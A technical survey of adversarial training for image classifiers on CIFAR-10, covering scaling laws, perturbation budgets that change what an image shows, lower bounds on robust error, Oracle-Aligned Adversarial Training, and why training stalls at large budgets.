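Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that abundant data weakens the trade-off. They trained the same ViT-B/2 with 50 million generated images and several values of the TRADES weight β. Raising β, which penalizes changed predictions more heavily, added almost no robustness. Between β = 2 and β = 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69%. The best AutoAttack accuracy, at β = 3, was only nine test images higher than at β = 2.

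### Larger networks and longer training

With enough images, both a larger network and longer training help. Wu and colleagues compared the ViT-B/2 with the larger ViT-L/2.

| Network | Epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Switching to the larger network added 0.86 points of robust accuracy, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.21. The two changes increased training time by about the same factor, because the larger network took 3.25 times as long per training step. The gap between the two gains is 35 test images, which is too small a difference between single runs to show that longer training is the better choice in general.

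The larger network gained another 2.80 points between 2,000 and 10,000 epochs, whereas in Rice and colleagues' experiments robustness began to decline soon after epoch 100. The architectures and learning rates differ, but the supply of images is the most obvious reason Wu and colleagues could train so much longer and still use the final network.

### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this progress could go. They fitted a formula for test loss to the results of many training runs, as other researchers had done for language models. Their main version, with the fitted constants put in, is

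L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16.

L is the TRADES loss with β = 5 on attacked test images, so it mixes clean and robust performance. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. A lower FID means better images, and 0 means no measurable difference.

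The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. Both shrink towards zero with scale. The third term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower, though better images can. A straight line fitted to the runs converts loss into accuracy under PGD-40:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

The runs covered eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, datasets of 5 million to 100 million images, and seven image generators with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The formula also predicted the loss well on images from two generators left out of the fit. It predicted the loss poorly on the lowest-quality images, so Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more complex version that worked on those too.

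According to the formula, network size and the number of images should increase at about the same rate, and the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training compute. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the record network. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

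Putting different values into the formula gives the predictions below.

| Network and data | FID | Loss | PGD-40 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters, 100 million images | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71.0 |
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images | 1.65 | 0.70 | 73.7 |
| Unlimited parameters and images | 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7 |
| Best use of 10^30 operations | 0 | 0.49 | 88.7 |
| Unlimited parameters and images | 0 | 0.48 | 89.8 |

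The first row is the edge of the fitted range. The second corresponds to the network that Bartoldson and colleagues used to take first place on RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They note that PGD-40 accuracy is usually about a point higher than AutoAttack accuracy, so the prediction is roughly one point too low. This is a good prediction for a dataset five times larger than any in the main fit, though 200 million of the 500 million images were repeats and the training data also included some real photographs.

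The last row is the plateau near 90%, which assumes perfect synthetic images. With the best generator in the study, the plateau is about 84%, so much of the remaining improvement would have to come from better images.

The plateau is also much less certain than the prediction for the record network. It requires extending the line that relates accuracy to loss from a loss of about 0.7, near the lowest reached in training, down to 0.48. The line cannot hold all the way to zero loss, where it gives an accuracy of 126%. The more complex version of the formula has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87% on the same line. Bartoldson and colleagues see support for their figure in the fact that it is close to their estimate of human accuracy, also about 90%, but two reasonable formulas differ by three points, which suggests that the match may be partly luck.

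They estimate that reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years. The formula would allocate this compute to training a network of 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. Their record network needed a little over 10^21 operations, about a billionth as many.

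The 10^30 compute estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy. Accuracy rises so slowly near the plateau that a target one point lower would need about 300 times less compute. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion that scaling up current methods cannot realistically reach 90%.

The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues partially tests the formula on another architecture. For a WideResNet with as many parameters, the formula predicts robust accuracy of about 73% under PGD-40, or 72% under AutoAttack, even if every repeated image counts as new. Wu and colleagues report 74.97%. If that score holds up, the constants describe WideResNets trained in one particular way, and a better architecture can beat the predicted curve. It is unknown whether such an architecture would also have a higher plateau.

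Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models and found that robustness improved with both data and model size. However, they used ImageNet and attacks such as geometric masks and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change, so their results cannot confirm or refute a plateau for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

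Bartoldson and colleagues based their formula only on runs at 8/255, and it has no term for epsilon, so its constants may be quite different at 4/255 or 16/255. Schmidt and colleagues varied both the budget and the number of training images on CIFAR-10, but they used only subsets of the original 50,000 images. If their ε² rule held for photographs, a network at 16/255 would need four times as many images as one at 8/255 to reach the same robust accuracy, provided that accuracy was still attainable at the larger budget.

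## Budgets large enough to change what an image shows

Adversarial training assumes that a person would still give every altered image its original label. A large enough budget breaks this assumption, and more training images cannot fix that. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. The training loss still penalises the network for any answer other than "frog". To lower that loss, the network has to give less weight to the features that make the image look like a deer, but it needs those features to recognise real deer.

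A perturbation is label-changing if it stays within the budget but a person would no longer give the perturbed image its original label. Whether an attack produces one depends on both epsilon and the network being attacked. Attacks on standard models mostly look like noise, because these models rely on fragile features that people don't notice. A robust network uses few of those features, so an attack has to alter the ones it does use, which are closer to what people see. Because adversarial training always attacks the current network, it may produce more images that no longer match their labels as the network becomes more robust.

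### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of error on altered images. As Addepalli and colleagues summarise it, a network is too sensitive if its answer changes when a person's would not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when a person's would change. Standard models are prone to the first error, and networks trained to resist very large changes may be prone to the second.

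Robust accuracy compares every prediction with the original label, so it detects only one of these errors. The table below assumes that the network classified the original image correctly.

| | Network keeps the original label | Network changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps the original label | Correct, scores as correct | Excessive sensitivity, scores as an error |
| Person sees another class | Excessive invariance, scores as correct | May be correct, scores as an error |

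If the budget allows perturbations that change the class people see in an image, a network can raise its robust accuracy by still predicting the original class. A constant classifier is the extreme case, because no attack can change its prediction.

### What people see at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether such perturbations already occur at the usual budget. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on their best network, which then misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of those images through a web page, in batches of 100. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked in their own time over several days, so time pressure does not explain their mistakes. They also classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, classified the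 altered versions as a fourth participant.

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 1,675 of the altered images they saw, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly classify the 7,371 images on which the attack had failed. That makes 9,046 correct answers out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from the remaining 9.54%.

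Part of that 9.54% comes from images that people would misread without the attack. The participants' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. If this means percentage points, they misread about 11% of the originals, which is roughly 300 images or 3 of the 9.54 points. This is unsurprising because the 2,629 images include about 630 that the network, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, misclassified before the attack, and some of those are probably hard for people as well.

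Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images directly, using a rule that allows for lucky guesses and individual mistakes. An image was valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of them, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. The others showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

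Both counts are rough, since they come from three people who knew the dataset and the research. They also apply to attacks on one very robust network, and the share of invalid images would probably be smaller for a standard model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks on networks trained for robustness fool people more easily. In earlier experiments by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), attacks on ordinary networks lowered accuracy only when people had to answer quickly.

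AutoAttack looks for changes that fool a network rather than people, so a search for changes that fool people could find more label-changing perturbations within the same 8/255 budget. The 7% and 10% figures are therefore not upper limits.

The weaker attacks used in training can have the same effect. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied their ten-step training attack to a picture of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. This single example doesn't show how often training at 8/255 uses a wrong label.

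### Judgements at 16/255 and above

Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and conclude that no perturbation within that budget changes the label a person would give. The human study contradicts this for at least some images. Differences between the networks may partly explain the disagreement. The networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained for their main comparison had about 50% robust accuracy at 8/255, well below the network in the human study, so attacks on them may have produced fewer label-changing perturbations.

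Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to score networks by their average accuracy over all test budgets from zero to a sensible maximum. They proposed 16/255 and 30/255 as maximums after looking at images altered with PGD.

| Budget | Published judgement | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Imperceptible, label unchanged | Addepalli and colleagues | Sample images |
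| 8/255 | 7.3% of images invalid after attack | Bartoldson and colleagues | Three people and GPT-4 |
| 16/255 | Barely detectable | Bouniot and colleagues | Sample images |
| 16/255 | Some images partly changed, others apparently unchanged | Addepalli and colleagues | Sample images |
| 30/255 | Class severely altered and hard to recognise | Bouniot and colleagues | Sample images |
| 32/255 | Clearly visible, label changed in many cases | Addepalli and colleagues | Sample images |

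The judgements agree most closely on the largest budgets. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that robustness at 32/255 has no practical relevance, and Bouniot and colleagues hold that people no longer recognise the class beyond 30/255. The judgement that 16/255 is "barely detectable" is harder to accept, because that budget allows every label-changing perturbation that 8/255 allows.

The epsilon at which labels start to change differs between images, and Addepalli and colleagues found that it depends heavily on contrast. In their examples, high-contrast photographs kept their class even at large budgets, while low-contrast ones took on another class at smaller budgets. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that often have low contrast, they set the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255 instead of 8/255.

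Whether a perturbation within a large budget changes the class an image shows also depends on the type of attack. The gradient-free Square Attack generally leaves the class recognisable at 16/255. By penalising the attack for visible differences, Addepalli and colleagues produced altered images at 24/255 and 32/255 that still resembled the originals.

### Errors that no classifier can avoid

If an attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same image, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used this fact in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) to calculate the lowest robust error that any classifier, regardless of architecture or training, could achieve on a set of images from two classes.

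The calculation can be drawn as a conflict graph, in which each image is a point and a line joins two images of different classes if their balls of radius ε overlap. Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs, and the only conflicts are between one cat and three dogs. A classifier can get that cat wrong and everything else right, so the lowest possible error is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If three different cats each conflicted with a different dog, the classifier would get at least three images wrong, an error of at least 1.5%. With two classes and equally weighted images, the minimum number of errors equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen with no image in more than one pair.

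With more than two classes, three or more images can conflict at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) represents these conflicts with a conflict hypergraph, in which a hyperedge can join any number of images. A group of images forms a hyperedge if their labels all differ and their balls share at least one point.

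At a common point, the classifier's probabilities for the various classes add up to at most 1. Let qᵥ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of image v anywhere in its ball, and let pᵥ be the weight of the image in the dataset. The highest possible robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program:

maximise Σ pᵥqᵥ, subject to qᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 over the images in each hyperedge.

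A single image also counts as a hyperedge, which keeps each qᵥ at or below 1. The balls around three equally common images from three classes can overlap in pairs without any point lying in all three. A classifier can then split its probability equally between the two possible labels in each overlap, for an expected accuracy of 50%. If all three balls share a point, the three probabilities must sum to at most 1 there, so the best possible accuracy is 33%.

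For ℓ∞ attacks, only the distances between pairs matter, because the balls are cubes with parallel sides, and a group of such cubes shares a common point whenever every pair overlaps. Euclidean balls lack this property, so the ℓ2 calculation must also include larger groups.

Solving the full program for ten classes takes too much computation, so Dai and colleagues solved versions that left out the larger hyperedges. Dropping constraints cannot lower the calculated accuracy, so the result is still a lower limit on error. The limit was also close to exact at moderate budgets. The CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 budget of 3 had about 3 million hyperedges of three images and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the limit.

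The next table compares these limits for CIFAR-10 with the errors of trained networks. The ℓ2 limits come from Dai and colleagues. The ℓ∞ limits follow from the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured, which rules out any conflict at budgets below about 27/255.

| Norm | Budget | Lowest possible error on the training images | Error of a trained network on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
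| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0% | 26.29% (Bartoldson and colleagues, AutoAttack) |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 0% | 73.27% (PGD training at 16/255, GAMA-PGD) |
| ℓ∞ | 32/255 | Above 0% | 88.52% (Lin, AutoAttack) |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% (best certified network) |
| ℓ2 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% (best certified network) |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are consistent. Every change within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 allows all of them. If the lowest error is zero at that ℓ2 budget, it must also be zero at ℓ∞ 8/255.

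The gaps between the last two columns overstate how badly networks do on images they have seen, because the limits describe training images and the networks were tested on new ones. The certified errors are also upper bounds, because they include images whose robustness nobody could prove. Dai and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on 3,000 images of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget where the lowest possible error was near zero, the network's error was about 60%, not far below the 67% that a constant classifier would have had. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between robust networks and the limit widens with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10.

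These limits apply to the number of misclassified images, whereas training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. Dai and colleagues report that Bhagoji and colleagues calculated limits for cross-entropy with two classes in 2021. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers many classes and other losses.

A limit of zero at 8/255 is compatible with the human study because the two measure different things. The conflict graph contains a conflict only when an attacker can make two images in the collection identical. An altered horse can look like a dog to a person without being close, pixel by pixel, to any photograph of a dog in CIFAR-10. A classifier with zero error at 8/255 would still have to label that image a horse, which is excessive invariance. The limit therefore shows that the original labels are consistent with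 one another on these images, but not that people would agree with them after an attack.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) for budgets at which some altered images keep their class and others don't. The "oracle" is the label a person would give. Asking people to label altered images during training would be far too slow, so the method uses the network's own predictions instead. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with a maximum budget of 16/255.

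1. The training budget is 4/255 for the first quarter of the 110 epochs. It then rises steadily to 16/255 at the end of training, passing 8/255 at the halfway point and 12/255 after three quarters.
2. Up to 12/255, training resembles TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, except that the attack raises the cross-entropy loss.
3. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of batch. For the first, the attack searches within a reference budget at least as large as 16/255, where it is more likely to change what the image shows. The program then clips the change to the current budget. The network trains on the clipped image, but its target mixes its predictions for the original and for the image at the reference budget.
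4. For the second kind of batch, the attack must raise the loss while keeping the altered image similar to the original. The target is simply the network's prediction for the original.

If δᵣ is the change found at the reference budget, the mixed target in step 3 is

α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δᵣ).

The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 during the last quarter of training. Suppose the network gives a frog photograph a probability of 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the version at the reference budget 40% for "frog" and 55% for "deer". With α = 0.8, the target for the clipped image is 80% frog and 15% deer, so the network no longer has to be as confident about that image as it was about the original.

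In step 4, the attack maximises the cross-entropy loss minus λ times the learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which measures the visible difference between two images by comparing the features a network extracts from them. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during the last quarter of training. LPIPS normally uses a network trained only on unaltered images, but Addepalli and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was needed to distinguish attacks that change an image's class from attacks that don't. They therefore computed LPIPS with a running average of the weights of the network being trained.

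The method depends on the network's prediction changing at roughly the same perturbation size as a person's would. If it changes at a much smaller one, the mixed target trains the network to repeat its error. This risk is smaller because step 3 starts only after three quarters of training, when the network is fairly robust, and because the original prediction still makes up at least 80% of the target.

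The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 networks.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| OA-AT | 16/255 | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

OA-AT has almost the same clean accuracy as AWP at 8/255 and is more robust at both test budgets. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, it scores 22.05% and AWP scores 19.23%. In the larger WideResNet-34-10, OA-AT also raises AutoAttack accuracy, from 56.17% to 58.04% at 8/255 and from 23.11% to 26.57% at 16/255. Over three runs with the ResNet-18, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

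Ordinary PGD training at 16/255 still gives the higher robust accuracy at that test budget, though its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. Addepalli and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks at 16/255 include perturbations that change an image's correct label, which a network should not have to resist, and they prefer to judge the network by Square Attack and another gradient-free attack. This is reasonable in principle, but unless people check the altered images, nobody can tell how many of the network's errors at 16/255 a person would share.

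Addepalli and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version | Clean | GAMA-PGD at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| No mixed targets | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| No LPIPS penalty | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Neither | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| Neither, with a constant budget of 16/255 | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |

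The mixed targets and the LPIPS penalty together add 3.08 points of clean accuracy and 0.91 points of robust accuracy at 8/255, but they lower accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 by 2.20 points. Accuracy under Square Attack also falls by 0.85 points, which should not have happened if the network had lost robustness only to label-changing perturbations. Some of the gain in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from weaker robustness in general.

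The gradual rise in the budget contributes more. Without the other two parts, replacing a constant budget of 16/255 with the rising one adds 5.52 points of clean accuracy and 2.90 points of robust accuracy at 8/255, but lowers accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 by about one point. Raising the budget slowly accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in clean accuracy between the full method and the last row, and it requires no judgement about what an altered image shows.

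## Why multi-step training stalls at large budgets

If the budget is large from the start, PGD training can fail to reduce the loss even on the training images, and the network ends up as a constant classifier or close to one. This is the opposite of robust overfitting, in which a network fits its attacked training images too closely. It is a worse problem than lost clean accuracy, and raising the budget gradually may also prevent it.

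This failure is easy to recognise from the loss. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, on every image, and no attack can raise it. Liu and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.307 for CIFAR-10 networks with random weights under attack at 8/255. Training therefore starts very close to a constant classifier, and a stalled run stays close to one.

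Shaeiri and colleagues used multi-step training on a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets. Above about 16/255, the loss on attacked training images hardly fell. The same happened on MNIST above about 0.35, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On MNIST they also tried another weight initialisation, two optimisers with several learning rates, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, a different network and other PGD settings, but none of these made multi-step training work at 0.4. Longer training would probably not have helped either, because the loss and the weights had almost stopped changing between epochs.

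### When zero weights are the best weights

Linear classifiers show how a large budget can make a constant answer optimal. For two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Liu and colleagues write the loss under an ℓ∞ attack as the average over the images of

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)),

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Each unit of weight lets the attacker move the score by ε in the wrong direction, whichever pixel value it applies to. On average, the same unit moves the score in the right direction by at most half the difference between the two classes' mean values for that pixel.

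If ε is larger than this half-difference everywhere, the perturbation subtracts more from the average score than each nonzero weight adds, so the average score points to the wrong class unless all weights are zero. Because the loss is convex, the average loss with any nonzero weights must then exceed log 2, the loss at zero weights. For example, if the average images of two classes differ by at most 40/255 at any pixel value, the best linear classifier at every budget from 20/255 upward has zero weights, and its output does not depend on the image.

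Liu and colleagues proved that a budget with this effect also exists for linear classifiers with three or more classes. They showed that, even below this critical budget, a larger ε leaves fewer directions in which moving the weights away from zero brings any improvement.

The theorem does not extend to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. It also cannot mean that a constant classifier is the best possible one for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, because the training images are far enough apart for a nonlinear classifier to classify them all correctly at that budget. The theorem is still suggestive, because common initialisation methods set a deep network's weights close to zero.

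### Gradients that jump

Deep networks have a second difficulty, which comes from the attack's dependence on the weights. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to the weights θ. Liu and colleagues proved that, for two sets of weights,

‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖ ≤ a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εb.

The constant a limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights when the image is fixed, and b limits how quickly it changes with the image when the weights are fixed. In ordinary training ε is zero, so only the first term remains, and the gradients at two nearby sets of weights must be similar. The term 2εb does not shrink as the weights move closer together. A tiny change in the weights can make a different altered image the most damaging one, and the gradient then jumps because the two altered images can be up to 2ε apart.

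Their illustration has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which is low when θx is negative. The attacker maximizes the loss by raising x to 1 + ε if θ is positive and lowering it to 1 − ε if θ is negative. The worst input therefore changes abruptly at θ = 0, and so does the slope of the loss.

| Budget ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 | Size of jump | Where the loss is lowest |
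|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | As far below 0 as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | As far below 0 as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | At θ = 0 |

At ε = 0.6, lowering θ still reduces the loss on both sides of zero, but much more slowly once θ is negative. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can reverse the sign of x, so moving θ away from zero in either direction raises the loss. The example shows both problems: a kink that sharpens as ε grows, and a budget beyond which the best weight is zero.

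For a smooth loss, standard theory guarantees that the gradient shrinks towards zero during training if the steps are suitably small. The jumps remove that guarantee, so Liu and colleagues could only bound how often the gradient exceeds some multiple γ of εb. The steps of their proof give a bound of 4/(γ − 2)², slightly weaker than the formula they print. In a long enough run, at most one step in 16 therefore has a gradient above 10εb. This upper bound allows large gradients late in training but doesn't prove that they occur.

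### What happens on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks at different budgets and recorded the gradients during the first and last 2,000 weight updates. At the start, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and both the weights and the error on attacked training images moved away from their initial values more slowly. At the end, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but grew with epsilon in adversarial training, which suggests that the weights were still fluctuating instead of settling.

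Gradients are small at the start of training, which favours a high learning rate, but they are large and erratic by the end, which favours a low one. This conflict may be why Liu and colleagues found adversarial training more sensitive to the learning rate at large budgets.

They also measured the curvature of the loss around the final weights. Larger budgets led to sharper minima, where a small movement of the weights raises the loss more. To test whether changes in the attack were responsible, they moved the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two points. Along a random direction, the perturbations were nearly the same. Along the direction of greatest curvature, they were much less alike, and robust error rose sharply. This fits well with the theory that changes in the attack make the minima sharper.

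However, the CIFAR-10 experiments used budgets of at most 8/255, and none of those runs stalled. They show difficulties that increase with the budget, but linking these difficulties to outright failure at 16/255 or 32/255 is an extrapolation.

Some networks stall because a whole layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) dies. A ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and it is called dead if its input is negative for every training image. Adversarial training tends to produce dead units because an attacker cannot change an output that is always zero. If every unit in a layer is dead, the later layers receive no information about the image, so the network gives a constant answer. The gradient also cannot pass back through the dead layer, so the layers before it stop learning.

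According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens in narrow networks at large budgets. It is less likely to explain the ResNet-50 failures, because residual networks have shortcut connections that carry information around each block of layers.

### Starting from a network trained at 8/255

Shaeiri and colleagues avoided the stall with extended adversarial training, which takes a network already trained at 8/255 and trains it for five more epochs at a larger budget. With this method, the loss on attacked training images fell at both 16/255 and 32/255. The table gives the resulting percentage accuracies under PGD with 200 steps.

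| Training | Clean | Test budget 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then five epochs at 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then five epochs at 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

The five epochs at 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised robust accuracy at that budget by 14 points. Training at 32/255 gave a much worse tradeoff. Compared with the network that finished at 16/255, the resulting network had 42 points less clean accuracy and only six points more robust accuracy at a test budget of 32/255, and it was less robust at both smaller budgets.

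Even the 16% may be too high, because Shaeiri and colleagues did not run stronger attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks. They reasoned that robust accuracy at large budgets was already low. For Lin's network at 32/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was more than four points lower than under PGD.

Training failed when it started from a standard model, so it had to start from a network that was already robust. This is probably because a standard model under a strong attack is confidently wrong. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.1%, its loss is 6.9, three times that of a classifier that ignores the image and gives every class the same probability. The quickest way to reduce the loss may therefore be to ignore the image too. A network trained at 8/255 still classifies 18% of images correctly under attack at 16/255, so further training can start from predictions that still use the image.

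Plots of the loss on MNIST offer some support for the idea that the starting weights matter. Shaeiri and colleagues calculated the loss at 200 points on a straight line between the initial and final weights. The curve from random weights was bowl-shaped at small budgets but not at large ones. The curve from a robust network's weights was close to a bowl even at a larger budget. The loss at the original, smaller budget also stayed low along this second line, so training seems to have searched only among weights that were already robust at that budget. This evidence is limited because each plot covers a single line through a space of many thousands of weights, and training does not follow a straight path.

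### Why other networks could train at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues successfully trained a ResNet-18 with PGD at a constant budget of 16/255, so such a budget does not always cause a stall. This does not strictly conflict with the ResNet-50 failures, because 16/255 was only the approximate edge of the range in which they occurred. Lin's PreActResNet-18 is harder to reconcile with those failures, because it still learned something at 32/255, well inside that range. Unless its budget also rose during training, the stall depends on more than epsilon.

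The training attacks differed in strength. Shaeiri and colleagues increased the PGD steps in proportion to the budget, using 20 at 16/255 and 40 at 32/255, while Lin used half as many at each budget. A weaker attack leaves more of the training images correctly classified early on, which could help a network escape from its initial state. The architectures and run lengths also differed. None of the experiments described here varied these settings one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

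Later comparisons also suggest that starting from a robust network may matter little where ordinary training already works. Addepalli and colleagues tuned the two-stage method with PGD to a clean accuracy of about 80% and compared it with ordinary PGD training tuned in the same way. The two-stage method had an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.52% at 8/255, compared with 48.68% for ordinary training. Under GAMA-PGD at 16/255, it was slightly behind, with 17.81% against 18.18%.

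### Budget warm-up

Instead of changing the budget once, budget warm-up raises it gradually within a single run. Liu and colleagues took the idea from learning-rate warm-up, a common practice in which training begins with very small updates. Their linear schedule sets the budget at epoch d to

ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D,

where D is the length of the schedule. The cosine version replaces d/D with ½(1 − cos(πd/D)), which rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Both versions stop rising at a chosen target. For CIFAR-10 the target was 8/255, with ε_min = 0 and ε_max = 16/255, so both schedules reached the target at d = D/2. At d = D/4, the linear budget is 4/255 and the cosine budget about 2.3/255.

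The clearest example of a schedule fixing failed training is on MNIST, where narrow networks at a budget of 0.4 failed to converge with a constant budget but trained successfully with either schedule. Wider networks also improved and trained with a broader range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring the same benefit, and some of those runs failed to converge at higher final learning rates.

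On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network, a convolutional design without shortcuts. They also tested a periodic version, which resets the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. It saves the network at the end of each period and combines the three networks' predictions. This adds no training time, but classifying an image takes three times as much computation. In the table, robust accuracy is the lower of two Auto-PGD results at 8/255, one for each of the attack's two losses.

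| Network | Predictions from | Budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Final network | Constant | 71.75 | 41.35 |
| VGG | Final network | Linear warm-up | 76.44 | 41.61 |
| VGG | Three networks | Constant | 71.67 | 43.44 |
| VGG | Three networks | Linear warm-up | 78.12 | 44.37 |
| ResNet-18 | Final network | Constant | 81.38 | 42.74 |
| ResNet-18 | Final network | Linear warm-up | 81.45 | 44.31 |
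| ResNet-18 | Three networks | Constant | 79.00 | 49.02 |
| ResNet-18 | Three networks | Linear warm-up | 79.74 | 49.32 |

Warm-up mainly raised the VGG network's clean accuracy, by about five to six points. For a single ResNet-18, it added 1.57 points of robust accuracy and almost no clean accuracy. Combining three networks improved the ResNet-18's robustness more, adding 6.28 points even with a constant budget. Liu and colleagues state that both schedules beat a constant budget in every case, but the single VGG network reached 41.12% with the cosine schedule, slightly less than with a constant budget.

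Some of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than easier optimisation. None of these networks stalled at 8/255, and Liu and colleagues used the final network after 200 epochs, by which time robust overfitting usually lowers accuracy. A run with warm-up spends less time at the full budget, so it may overfit less. The periodic version also includes a network saved at epoch 100, before most of the decline would have happened.

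Shaeiri and colleagues had mixed results with the same idea. On MNIST, they raised the budget by 0.01 per epoch and reached 91% robust accuracy at 0.4, one point more than with their two-stage method. On CIFAR-10, they tried several linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Addepalli and colleagues, however, found that a budget rising to 16/255 gave much better clean accuracy than a constant one.

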